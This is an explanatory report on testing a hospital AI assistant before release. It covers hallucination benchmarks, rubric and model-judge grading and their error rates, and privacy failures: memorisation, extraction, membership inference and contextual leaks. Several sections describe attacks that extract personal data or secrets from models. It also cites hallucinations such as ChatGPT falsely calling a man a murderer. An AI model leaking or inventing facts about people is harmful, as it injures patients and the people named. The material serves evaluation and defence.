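The experiments also show how useful such a test is during development. One change to the instructions cut major hallucinations in 25 notes from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. Another version, which extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, produced 25 major hallucinations, and the team dropped it. However, the comparisons used the same consultations each time, so some of the improvement may be specific to those 25 patients. Asgari and colleagues would need new transcripts to check this.

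The annotators earned £5 a note, so two reviews of all 450 notes would cost £4,500, plus the senior clinician's time. Most hospitals could afford that, at least for an occasional release. The hallucination and omission rates are less useful now because they come from one old model and mock consultations, and all the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company with a note-writing product. Clinicians who wrote notes from the same kind of transcript had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model.

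### Scoring against a rubric

Many medical benchmarks replace the doctor's line-by-line check with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should or should not contain. Physicians write the rubric and a language model decides whether each answer meets it. HealthBench Professional, which works this way, covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, and uses conversations that physicians wrote, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. OpenAI recommends it over the older HealthBench, which OpenAI thinks is close to its noise ceiling. GPT-6 Astra scores 64.7 out of 100 after an adjustment for length, 4.2 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores nineteen days after it published the card because it had misconfigured the first run.

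A score of 64.7 gives no hallucination rate, since an answer can lose points for leaving something out. It may not even fall when a hallucination appears. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this by planting errors. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model, had another model insert a single clinical error into each while leaving the rest alone, and scored both versions with the same rubric. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, invented studies and missed contraindications. (A few, such as omissions, are not hallucinations in the sense used here.)

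On three medical benchmarks, HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, the original and altered answers most often tied. Farrow and colleagues report the chance that the original beats the altered answer, counting a tie as half, so a useless rubric would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1. HealthBench did best, at 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. In one example, a hundredfold overdose barely changed the score.

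The likely reason is that a rubric catches an error only if its author thought to mention the relevant fact. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer should send a patient with chest pain to hospital, but can't list every wrong dose a model might invent. HealthBench Professional averages about two criteria per question, against more than eleven for HealthBench. In a separate experiment on pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria about specific facts, and tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%.

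Twelve clinicians reviewed 117 of the altered answers, with two clinicians reviewing each. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on only 69% of the answers, mostly because they differed over errors such as overconfidence and unnecessary urgency. They had no such trouble with wrong doses, which the rubrics were among the worst at detecting. Planted errors may differ from the ones models make unprompted, and nobody checked that the original answers were free of errors. Neither problem makes the rubrics an adequate hallucination test. A good HealthBench Professional score is a reason to try a model, but the hospital would still have to check summaries against records.

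### Legal questions and longer conversations

In law, the usual starting point is *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), a Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues of leading AI research tools for lawyers. HalluHard, by Fan and colleagues, reuses many of its questions, on topics such as changes in the law and bar exam problems, and adds 50 generated from past California bar exams and checked by a law student. HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on coding.

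A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers. The model under test must cite a source for every factual claim. In each domain except coding, Fan and colleagues ran 100 conversations and checked up to five claims per answer.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | With web search | GPT-5.2-thinking | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
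| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |

The first three rows give the share of checked claims that failed, while the coding row gives the share of answers with at least one error. The headline average of about 30% for Claude with web search therefore mixes two kinds of rate. Newer models have replaced both models in the table, and their rates may well be lower.

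Web search helped a lot with research papers and medical guidelines, but GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal questions with search than without. These were general models searching the open web, so a legal product with its own case database might do better or worse.

Search eliminated a much larger share of invented references than of unsupported content. On research questions, 28% of the claims from GPT-5.2-thinking had a reference problem without search, and 6% did with it. The share whose content the cited source didn't support fell only from 74% to 52%. A grader that only checked whether the cited papers existed would have passed most of these unsupported claims.

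In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose in answers to follow-up questions, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer came up again. Fan and colleagues think the models were building on their own mistakes, since they receive the whole conversation each time. In coding, rates fell in later answers, perhaps because the questions became narrower. If ward staff can ask the hospital's assistant follow-up questions, a test of single summaries will miss hallucinations in the later answers.

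### Checking claim by claim

A test can check a long answer against its sources by splitting it into separate claims. Fan and colleagues do this in four steps. First, a language model extracts the claims that come with a citation. A planner then searches for evidence, up to five times per claim, and stops when it has enough. Next, the program fetches web pages and PDFs in full and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. Finally, a judging model checks whether the cited source exists and supports the claim, and the claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails.

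Each step can distort the result. The extractor ignores claims without a citation, so the grader checks fewer claims from a model that cites less. The search can also miss evidence, as when the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), an older and widely used method, reads only the short snippets that a search engine returns. It rejected one true claim about particle physics because the supporting passage was deep inside a review article, while the judge with access to the full text accepted it. A hospital that gave its grader only extracts from a long record would get similar false alarms.

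The hardest part is deciding how strict to be. Fan and colleagues' judge rejected one reference because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a claim about a book on motivation because the sample classroom questions in the claim weren't in the book. Another automatic judge accepted the same claim as a fair paraphrase. The two human annotators disagreed in a similar way, with one wanting the source's own terms and the other accepting the same idea in different words. A narrow result could easily depend on whether "stable overnight" is a fair summary of four normal blood pressure readings, so the hospital's clinicians should settle such cases on practice examples and write down the rule before they grade the real ones.

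Checking is also slow. Two postgraduate students took about ten hours to extract and check some 120 claims from ten answers on research papers. The invented hospital's 500 summaries contain 10,000 claims. Checking a summary against a patient's record should be quicker than reading academic papers, but the time required helps explain why testers give the job to a model.

### How often model judges agree with experts

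On those ten answers, Fan and colleagues' judge agreed with the two students' consensus on 97% of decisions about whether the reference was right and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively, and SAFE's rates were 94% and 82%. For the legal questions, one annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on content. That annotator could see the judge's answer beforehand, which tends to raise agreement.

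*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, with 9,217 physician scores. It covers the quality of clinical reasoning, not hallucination specifically, but the results suggest that picking a judge by reputation is risky. On emergency department cases, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians 91% of the time, slightly more than physicians agreed with each other. On diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Claude agreed with physicians 28% of the time and GPT-5 30%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68%, about the same as another physician. No untrained judge matched physicians on all five tasks.

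Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open model on physicians' scores from between 2 and 46 local cases per task. Its agreement with physicians rose on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. Putting a few examples in the original model's instructions worked less reliably. The smaller model runs on a single large graphics processor, so a hospital could use it without sending patient data to another company.

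A release gate tests new builds, so its judge also has to be accurate on answers from models it hasn't seen, whose style of writing may differ. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case, has a useful design for testing this. It trained and tuned a judge on answers from 12 models, then checked it on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 others.

An agreement rate can still be misleading for a release gate. If 2% of the hospital's summaries are bad, a grader that approves everything agrees with the clinicians 98% of the time but catches none of the bad ones. Buckley and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when they left out a step that balanced high and low scores in the training data. On one task, the judge drifted towards the most common scores. Its raw agreement barely changed, but a measure that corrects for chance agreement fell from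 0.72 to 0.51.

The hospital needs two figures, the share of bad summaries that the grader catches and the share of sound ones that it clears. Farrow and colleagues report figures close to these for a claim-checking grader, a simplified version of SAFE. They ran it on 380 pairs of answers, each an original and a version with a planted error, that the HealthBench rubrics had scored as ties. The grader selected the planted error for checking in 88.7% of the pairs and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers.

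Some of those flags may mark real errors by o3, since nobody verified the originals. If they were all false alarms, the grader would clear only 45% of sound answers, and no sensible pass mark would work with it. Even a fairly accurate grader can produce this result. If it wrongly flags 4% of sound claims, independently of one another, it will flag about 56% of sound answers that contain 20 claims each.

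### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose the invented hospital lets a language model grade its 500 summaries. Let r be the true share of bad summaries, s the share of bad summaries that the grader catches, and c the share of sound summaries that it clears. The grader flags the bad summaries it catches, which make up r × s of the total, and also some sound ones, which make up (1 − r) × (1 − c). The observed rate is therefore

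q = rs + (1 − r)(1 − c)

If 2% of a build's summaries are bad, and the grader catches 90% of bad summaries and clears 97% of sound ones, then the share of summaries it flags is q = 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.0474, or about 4.7%.

| Expected number of summaries | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Sound | 14.7 | 475.3 | 490 |
| Total | 23.7 | 476.3 | 500 |

The hospital's limit is ten flagged summaries, so it would almost certainly block a build that meets its standard. Most of the flagged summaries are sound. Even a build that never hallucinated would have about 15 summaries flagged and would usually fail.

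Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

r = (q − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, the correction gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.02, the true rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect diagnostic test. It works only if s + c is greater than 1, meaning the grader is more likely to flag a bad summary than a sound one. Instead of correcting the observed rate, the hospital could raise the limit from 10 flagged summaries to 23.

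Both versions require the hospital to know s and c, and a small error in c can change whether the build passes. Suppose the hospital observes 4.74% and believes that c is 97%. If c is really 98%, the true rate is 3.1% and the build should fail. If c is really 96%, the true rate is 0.9% and the build should pass comfortably. An error in s matters much less: with c at 97%, the estimate stays between 1.8% and 2.3% for any s between 80% and 100%. The estimate is more sensitive to c because nearly all the summaries are sound, so a slight change in how often the grader flags them has a large effect on the total number of flags. If the formula gives a negative rate, c is probably higher than the hospital thought, or the sample was lucky.

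This also explains why a judge can be accurate enough for a benchmark but too inaccurate for a gate. Suppose a judge's s and c are both 88%. If the measured rates for two models are 60% and 30%, the corrected rates are about 63% and 24%, so the ranking doesn't change. But for a build with a true rate of 2%, the same judge would give a measured rate of 13.5%.

The hospital counts summaries, so it needs s and c per summary, not per claim. Both figures also have to come from summaries like those under test, because a build that writes longer summaries gives the grader more chances to raise a false alarm.

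To estimate c to within one percentage point, clinicians would have to grade about 1,100 sound summaries, more than twice as many as the test contains. This could be worthwhile if the hospital used the same grader for many similar builds. For a single release, it would be less work for the clinicians to grade the test's 500 summaries themselves.

A better way to share the work is for the model to screen all 500 summaries and for clinicians to read only the 24 or so that it flags. If they judge correctly, they dismiss the 15 false alarms and confirm the other 9. The confirmed share of all summaries is then rs, which doesn't depend on c. Dividing it by s gives the true rate: 1.8% / 0.9 = 2%.

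The hospital still has to estimate s. It can't do that by checking a few of the 476 summaries that the model cleared, because only about one of them is bad and a random sample of 100 would probably miss it. The practical method is to plant errors in sound summaries, as Farrow and colleagues did, and count how many the grader finds. The estimate depends heavily on which errors the hospital plants. When Farrow and colleagues added their error types to the rubric as explicit criteria, the grader caught 91% of the fabricated evidence but only 62% of the treatment errors. If the hospital planted mostly fabricated evidence and its assistant mostly made treatment errors, the nine summaries confirmed as bad would imply a true rate of about 2.9%, and the build should not have passed.

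## What counts as a privacy failure

The invented hospital's privacy test checks whether replies to unauthorised requests contain canaries, so it covers only contextual leaks. Other privacy tests check for memorised text, or whether an outsider can work out whose records were in the training data. A system can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a pass means little unless the tester says which failure the test covers.

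### Five kinds of failure

| Failure | What the recipient learns | Who the recipient is | Must it be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of memorised personal data | Text about a person from the training data | Anyone who can prompt the model | It must match the training text, which may be wrong or out of date |
| Revealed membership | That a person's record was in a dataset | Usually someone who already has a copy of the record | Yes |
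| Contextual leak | Something from a document or memory that the product legitimately holds | Someone who should not receive it in that setting | It must match the document or memory |
| Inferred trait | Something private that nobody told the model | Whoever supplied the text or reads the reply | No, since a wrong inference can also do harm |
| Invented personal fact | A false claim about a real person | Anyone who asks about that person | No, it is false by definition |

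Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, distinguish memorisation from inference, in which a model derives sensitive attributes from the text it is given. Deleting a person's records from the training data prevents the model from memorising them but does little to prevent inference. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony* (2026) cites work by Staab and colleagues in which models accurately deduced personal attributes from seemingly harmless text, and concludes that removing names no longer protects people.

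Revealing a person's membership in a dataset can disclose their diagnosis, for example if the dataset contains only patients of an HIV clinic. Makhlouf and colleagues also test whether products that search a collection of documents reveal membership. The attacker splits a document in two, submits one part as a question and compares the reply with the other part. A close match suggests that the collection contains the document. A relative with a copy of a family doctor's letter might use this method to find out whether a psychiatric ward has it on file.

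Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, also list five kinds of privacy incident, but they leave out membership and invented facts. They include leaks of whole conversations through a provider's security breach or privacy policy, which no test of the model would detect, and the gathering of scattered public facts. In their example of such gathering, ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions, in a comment in a web page's code.

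Mireshghallah and Li classified 1,322 research papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025. About 92% dealt with memorised training data or the protection of users' conversations. They argue that the most pressing harms are in other, neglected areas. Their count measures what researchers studied, not how often each kind of harm occurs.

### Contextual integrity

To identify a contextual leak, a tester needs a rule for who should receive what information. The rule is usually based on contextual integrity, a theory that the information scientist Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025) summarises it as the view that privacy is the appropriate flow of information. Judging a flow requires specifying five things: the subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle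 (the condition under which the information passes, such as consent or confidentiality).

Suppose the invented hospital's assistant tells a ward doctor that a patient has HIV. The patient is the subject, the hospital is the sender, acting through its assistant, and the doctor is the recipient. The information type is a diagnosis, and the condition is that the doctor uses it to treat the patient. This flow is appropriate. Giving the same diagnosis to a billing clerk would be a leak, because this hospital bills only by treatment codes and nights stayed. At a hospital whose insurers require a diagnosis on the bill, the clerk might be entitled to it.

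The clerk is a harder test than a stranger because the clerk could legitimately receive the information in another context, but not in this one. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) has a separate category for such people. Their role matters more than their job title. A ward doctor who looks up her ex-husband on another ward is not acting as his doctor. The purpose of sharing information can also determine whether it is a privacy failure. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a healthcare provider that passes records to an insurer for promotional reasons. The same insurer might properly receive those records to settle a claim.

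Test cases can change one element and hold the others fixed. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) includes an example in which a coworker knows that Jordan has a chronic illness, and only the person asking about it changes, from a specialist to a relative, an employer, a stranger or a journalist. In every version, Jordan has given permission to share the information. The right answers are less obvious than they look, since people who agree to sharing may not have journalists in mind.

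*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that contextual integrity is hard to put into practice. Social norms are difficult to define, and existing attempts mostly fix them in advance from legal codes, crowdsourced opinions or the researchers' own judgment. Engelmann and Nissenbaum accept that some information flows have no settled norm. The lack of a norm is a serious problem for a general chatbot but a smaller one for a hospital, which already has written access rules. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA also specifies who may receive different types of health information.

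Inference is a problem even with good access rules, as Engelmann and Nissenbaum acknowledge. Suppose the billing clerk properly sees a charge for antiretroviral drugs and asks the assistant what they are for. If the assistant replies that the patient has HIV, it has disclosed a diagnosis without opening the patient's record. It may also be wrong, because some people take these drugs to prevent infection. The assistant could safely explain what the drugs are generally used for, which the clerk could look up anyway, without drawing a conclusion about this patient.

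### Cases that divide the definitions

Suppose a model has memorised a doctor's office number from the hospital's website and gives it to a patient who wants an appointment. A test that counts every memorised phone number would record a failure, but under contextual integrity this use is appropriate because the number is there for patients to make appointments. Some uses of public information are still unacceptable, and Engelmann and Nissenbaum criticise companies that defend their data practices by saying they collect only "publicly available" data.

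If a firm's email addresses all follow the pattern first name, dot, last name, a model can produce an employee's address without having seen it. The address is real and personal, but the model hasn't memorised it, and the person asking could have worked it out just as easily. Blocking a release over this would be odd unless the firm kept its addresses confidential.

A summary might mention "a firefighter in her forties, burned in last week's warehouse fire". This phrase contains no name, date of birth or record number, so a filter that looks for identifiers would let it through, but many people in town could identify her. If the reader has no right to her record, this is a contextual leak. The hospital's definition of a privacy failure should therefore cover details that together identify a patient.

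The hardest case is a correct guess. Suppose a visitor asks about an elderly patient whose record the assistant can't access. Because many patients his age have diabetes, the assistant says he has it too, and it happens to be right. Nothing has leaked from the record, but the visitor now believes something true and private about the patient. A grader who compares the reply with the record can't tell the guess from a leak.

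### Does a reconstructed address show memorisation?

Researchers face the same difficulty when they test for memorised training data. Huang, Shao and Chang (2022), in *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, tested GPT-Neo, a family of small open models whose training data included emails from the energy company Enron. They collected 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses, leaving out Enron's own addresses because their naming pattern made them too easy to guess.

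The largest model completed 8.8% of email addresses correctly when given the 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) that preceded each one in the training data. With only the owner's name, in the format of an email header, it got 1.2% right. Adding the domain and five example addresses from it raised this to 37%, but a simple rule for combining names got 47%, so most of that success is weak evidence of memorisation. However, the header prompt worked about six times as well on addresses from the training data as on others, which suggests that the model had memorised some of them.

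Luo, Chen and colleagues argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (January 2026) that such tests greatly overstate memorisation because the prompt often gives away much of the answer. They measure this with an overlap score. For an email address, they find the longest run of characters that each side of the @ shares with the prompt, ignoring punctuation and endings such as ".com". They then calculate the fraction of each side that its run covers and average the two fractions, weighted by length.

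In an invented example, the prompt is "name: Anna Berg, email:" and the correct address is anna.berg@gmail.com. The prompt contains all eight letters of "annaberg" and, in "email", four of the five letters of "gmail". The overlap is (8 + 4)/13, or about 0.92, so a correct answer would be very weak evidence of memorisation.

Luo and colleagues tested three models in 32 languages. All three had been trained on mC4, a public collection of web text, so the researchers could check what was in the training data. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number and counted exact matches.

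| Model | Parameters | Email addresses recovered | Phone numbers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT3-13B | 13 billion | 527 (1.08%) | 118 (0.23%) |
| mGPT3-1.3B | 1.3 billion | 364 (0.75%) | 91 (0.19%) |
| mGPT2-560M | 560 million | 111 (0.23%) | 17 (0.03%) |

For the largest model, the average overlap was 0.90 for the email addresses it recovered and 0.50 for those it missed. When Luo and colleagues counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. Many of the recovered phone numbers came from prompts that already contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax line. Prompts built around the owner's name recovered at most 0.06% of email addresses, and about 80% of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses.

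The paper's best evidence is a comparison with 16,826 cases that were not in the training data. Success rose with overlap in almost the same way for these as for the training cases, so a correct completion at high overlap doesn't show that the model had seen the address. Eight methods of inferring whether a case was in the training data also did little better than chance.

These results don't rule out memorisation. A model can memorise an address that is also easy to guess, and this method can't detect that. A few attempts also succeeded at low overlap, including one for an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20. When Luo and colleagues asked for lists of phone numbers, giving only a country code, the largest model produced 2,074 real ones. They call this negligible because it was 0.28% of the numbers generated, and some matches may be coincidences or public contact lines. But a low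 rate alone isn't enough to pass a gate that allows no leaks.

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII* (Nazare, Profico and colleagues, 2026) reports far more leakage from English web pages. Given the preceding 200 tokens, the open model GPT-J completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers. When the prompts were translated into four languages, the multilingual model Qwen2.5 7B recovered 59% to 69% as many email addresses as in English, while GPT-J recovered 15% to 17% as many.

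Translation usually leaves the names of people and companies unchanged, so it can preserve the cues that Luo and colleagues controlled for. The paraphrasing results are better evidence of memorisation. Rewording the prompts in English cut the number of recovered email addresses and Twitter handles to between a quarter and a third of the original number. If the models were only guessing from names, rewording should have mattered much less, provided it kept the names.

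Some memorisation is undisputed. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) trained small models on individual Enron employees' emails and found that the models had memorised three secrets already in the text. The secrets in those emails included credit card and social security numbers, which nobody can guess from a name. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) mentions both Luo and colleagues' criticism and findings that some open models can reproduce certain copyrighted books almost in full.

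Luo and colleagues also left out fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Mireshghallah and Li consider memorisation from initial training an overrated risk but fine-tuning a real one, because the model sees a small dataset many times. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuned models predicted personal details more confidently, although fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of details researchers could extract from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The hospital could take little reassurance from the January results if it fine-tuned a model on its own notes.

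A person whose private phone number reaches a stalker is harmed whether the model remembered it or guessed it. Even *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a paper from the think tank ICLE that argues memorisation is rare, accepts that verbatim reproduction is "neither necessary nor sufficient for privacy risk". The case for ignoring the cause is strong for phone numbers and diagnoses but weaker for predictable email addresses, which the stalker could guess without the model. A release decision should depend on what the recipient gains. The cause matters afterwards, when the developer chooses a remedy, because removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation but won't stop a model from guessing.

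### False statements about real people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, and nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the reply correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, according to the complaint that the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) filed for him with Norway's data protection authority.

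The story is a hallucination, and noyb argues that it also breaches data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway also applies, requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. In the complaint, noyb asks the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust its model, to restrict the use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb replied that a small disclaimer doesn't excuse spreading false information.

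ChatGPT no longer generates the story about Holmen, and noyb attributes the change to ChatGPT's access to web search, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. Web search may protect Holmen without changing what the underlying model would generate when search is off. In an earlier noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data.

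Holmen's complaint was still pending in November 2026, twenty months after filing, according to noyb's page on the case. Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now the lead authority. The complaint had argued against this, saying that OpenAI's Dublin office was probably a formality meant to secure the Irish regulator's "protection by inaction".

ICLE objects to treating hallucinations as leaks, because an invented claim isn't evidence that the model stored anything about the person. It considers mixtures of true details and false claims, like the one about Holmen, closer to defamation or inaccuracy. This distinction is useful for deciding what went wrong, and noyb's complaint is itself about accuracy, but one of the tests in a release gate still has to catch the false claim.

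The invented hospital's gate could miss a false claim about a patient. Suppose the billing clerk asks about a patient and the assistant wrongly says that she has HIV. The privacy test finds no canary, because the diagnosis wasn't in any record, and the hallucination test covers only summaries for staff entitled to them. To close the gap, someone has to read the 300 replies to unauthorised requests and count any personal claim about a patient, true or false.

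## Measuring privacy leakage before release

Besides the canaries that the invented hospital uses, developers and researchers have three kinds of privacy test. Each needs different access to the model and its data.

| Test | What the tester needs | Score | What a clean result can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted canaries | Control of the training data or the documents | The canary's rank among possible secrets, or the share of replies that contain it | Reworded or partial leaks, and leaks of text unlike the canary |
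| Extraction | Passages from the training data | Share of passages the model completes word for word | Passages that take more tries or a different prompt |
| Membership inference | Candidate records and, usually, the model's token probabilities | How well the attack separates training records from others | Whatever a stronger attack would find |
| Contextual-leak scenarios | Invented documents and a rule on who may receive what | Share of protected details that reach the wrong place | Situations that nobody wrote a scenario for |

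### Planted canaries

A developer can plant canaries in the training data to find out whether the model memorises text like them. *The Secret Sharer* introduced this procedure. The developer picks a format, such as "the door code is" followed by six digits, fills in a random number and adds the sentence to the training data a fixed number of times. After training, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to the sentence with each of the million possible codes, and ranks the codes from most to least likely. The canary's rank is the number of guesses an attacker would need if they guessed in that order.

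Researchers often convert the rank into a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible codes) − log₂(rank)

A canary halfway down the list has an exposure of 1, which is unremarkable, while one at the top has an exposure of 19.9. Nobody can work out a random code from its context, so a high exposure is much clearer evidence of memorisation than a correctly completed email address.

The result of a canary test applies only to text that resembles the canary and appears about as often in the training data. Models reproduce repeated text more readily, so a canary planted ten times is a poor guide to a phone number that appears once. A company that buys access to a finished model can't run this test, because the canary has to be planted before training.

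Canaries in documents are simpler. If the hospital uses random codes, searching the replies for them produces hardly any false alarms, but it can miss a code that the assistant spells out in words or reveals only in part. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) found that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its context, its harmless output carries some information about the secret. An attacking model trained to exploit this leakage recovered full US social security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Ward staff are unlikely to mount such an attack, but it is a serious concern for a product open to the public.

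### Extraction from the training data

To test for memorised text without planting any, a developer gives the model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checks whether it produces the rest. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. In the usual version, which goes back to work by Carlini and colleagues in 2021 and 2022, the prompt is 50 tokens long and the model must reproduce the next 50 exactly. The model makes one attempt and always picks the most likely next token (greedy sampling). The score is the share of passages it completes.

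Greedy sampling, which always picks the most likely token, can miss passages that ordinary users would get. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage that the open model Pythia 12B reproduced for 36 tokens under greedy sampling. The model ranked the next correct token second, so greedy sampling chose a different one and the output never returned to the passage. Under ordinary sampling, which sometimes picks a less likely token, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so a user could expect to see it after about six tries.

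A match is also weaker evidence of memorisation when the text is short. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. Email addresses and phone numbers are closer to ten tokens than to 50, so a test for leaked personal data especially needs a comparison with text the model was not trained on.

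Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a rule for identifying memorised passages. The tester scores a set of control passages that were not used to train the model and chooses an acceptable rate of false claims of memorisation. With 999 controls and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest control score, and a training passage counts as memorised only if its score is higher. The rule works only if the controls resemble the training passages and are really absent from the training data.

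This limits false claims of memorisation, but not how many memorised passages the test misses. Cooper and colleagues note that researchers in the field generally consider overclaiming the worse error. For a release gate, missing a leak is worse, because it can harm someone, while a false alarm mostly wastes the developer's time. A developer therefore shouldn't treat every passage below the threshold as safe.

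### Why one sample is not enough

Suppose a model has probability q of revealing a secret each time someone sends a certain prompt. The chance that it keeps the secret through n independent tries is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance that it reveals the secret at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q, the chance that a single sample leaks the secret, is 0.1%, a one-sample test misses the leak 99.9% of the time. The chance of at least one leak reaches about 50% after 693 samples and 95% after about 2,995. A user who keeps pressing "regenerate", or many users asking the same question, can therefore get a secret that the test missed.

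Hayes and colleagues build this formula into the extraction test. The tester chooses a number of tries, n, and a probability, p, and counts a passage as extractable if the probability that the model produces it at least once in n tries is p or more. Instead of drawing all those samples, the tester can multiply the model's probabilities for each correct token to get q, then use the formula to calculate the probability for n tries. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, includes the same measure and notes that drawing the samples directly would take an extreme amount of computation.

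On 10,000 Enron emails, greedy sampling extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B, but the maximum under ordinary sampling with unlimited tries was 9.04%. The choice of test can also change which model looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, but a lower rate under ordinary sampling at every number of tries that Hayes and colleagues compared. Greedy sampling can also overstate the risk when a user makes only a few attempts. If the tester counts only passages that are 99.9% certain to appear, ordinary sampling from Pythia 2.8B takes about 169 tries to match the greedy rate.

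Hayes and colleagues let the developer choose n and p, and suggest an n larger than the number of queries an attacker can make. Limiting queries per user could keep attackers below n, though they can open more accounts. The number of queries greatly affects how much text can be extracted. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out verbatim within 100,000 queries. Some of the remaining passages would take longer than the age of the universe to extract at a thousand queries a second. Cooper and colleagues propose calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with controls and is nearly certain to appear within a realistic number of queries.

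If its supplier doesn't provide token probabilities, the hospital can't calculate q and has to draw samples instead. Suppose each of its 300 unauthorised requests has a 0.1% chance of producing a canary. The build then has a 74% chance of leaking nothing in the test and passing. If people send 3,000 such requests once the assistant is in use, the chance of at least one leak is 95%.

The risk could also come from a single request. Suppose 299 of the requests are safe and the other one leaks 10% of the time. Sending each request once has a 10% chance of finding the leak, and sending each one ten times raises that chance to 65%. The hospital must use the product's own sampling settings, because greedy decoding would give the same reply all ten times.

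Real attackers also change their wording. *PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks that extract personal data, found that repeated and varied queries could raise the extraction rate up to fivefold, even with a limited number of queries. A test that repeats one prompt can still understate the risk.

### Membership inference

A membership inference test measures how well an attacker can tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Most of these tests use whole passages or documents. *EL-MIA* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2025) instead tests single details, such as a name or phone number. The attacker has a sentence with one detail blanked out, some candidates for the blank, and access to the model's token probabilities.

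Their best attacks compare each candidate with similar alternatives. For a candidate e in a sentence S, the score is

log P(e | S) − log(average P of the alternatives | S)

Suppose the sentence is "____ attended the clinic on Tuesday". If the model gives one name a probability of 0.0004, and five similar names average 0.0001, the score is the log of their ratio, log 4, or about 1.4. The attacker guesses that the name was in the training data if the score is above a chosen threshold. The score compares the name with similar ones because a common name gets a high probability in almost any sentence.

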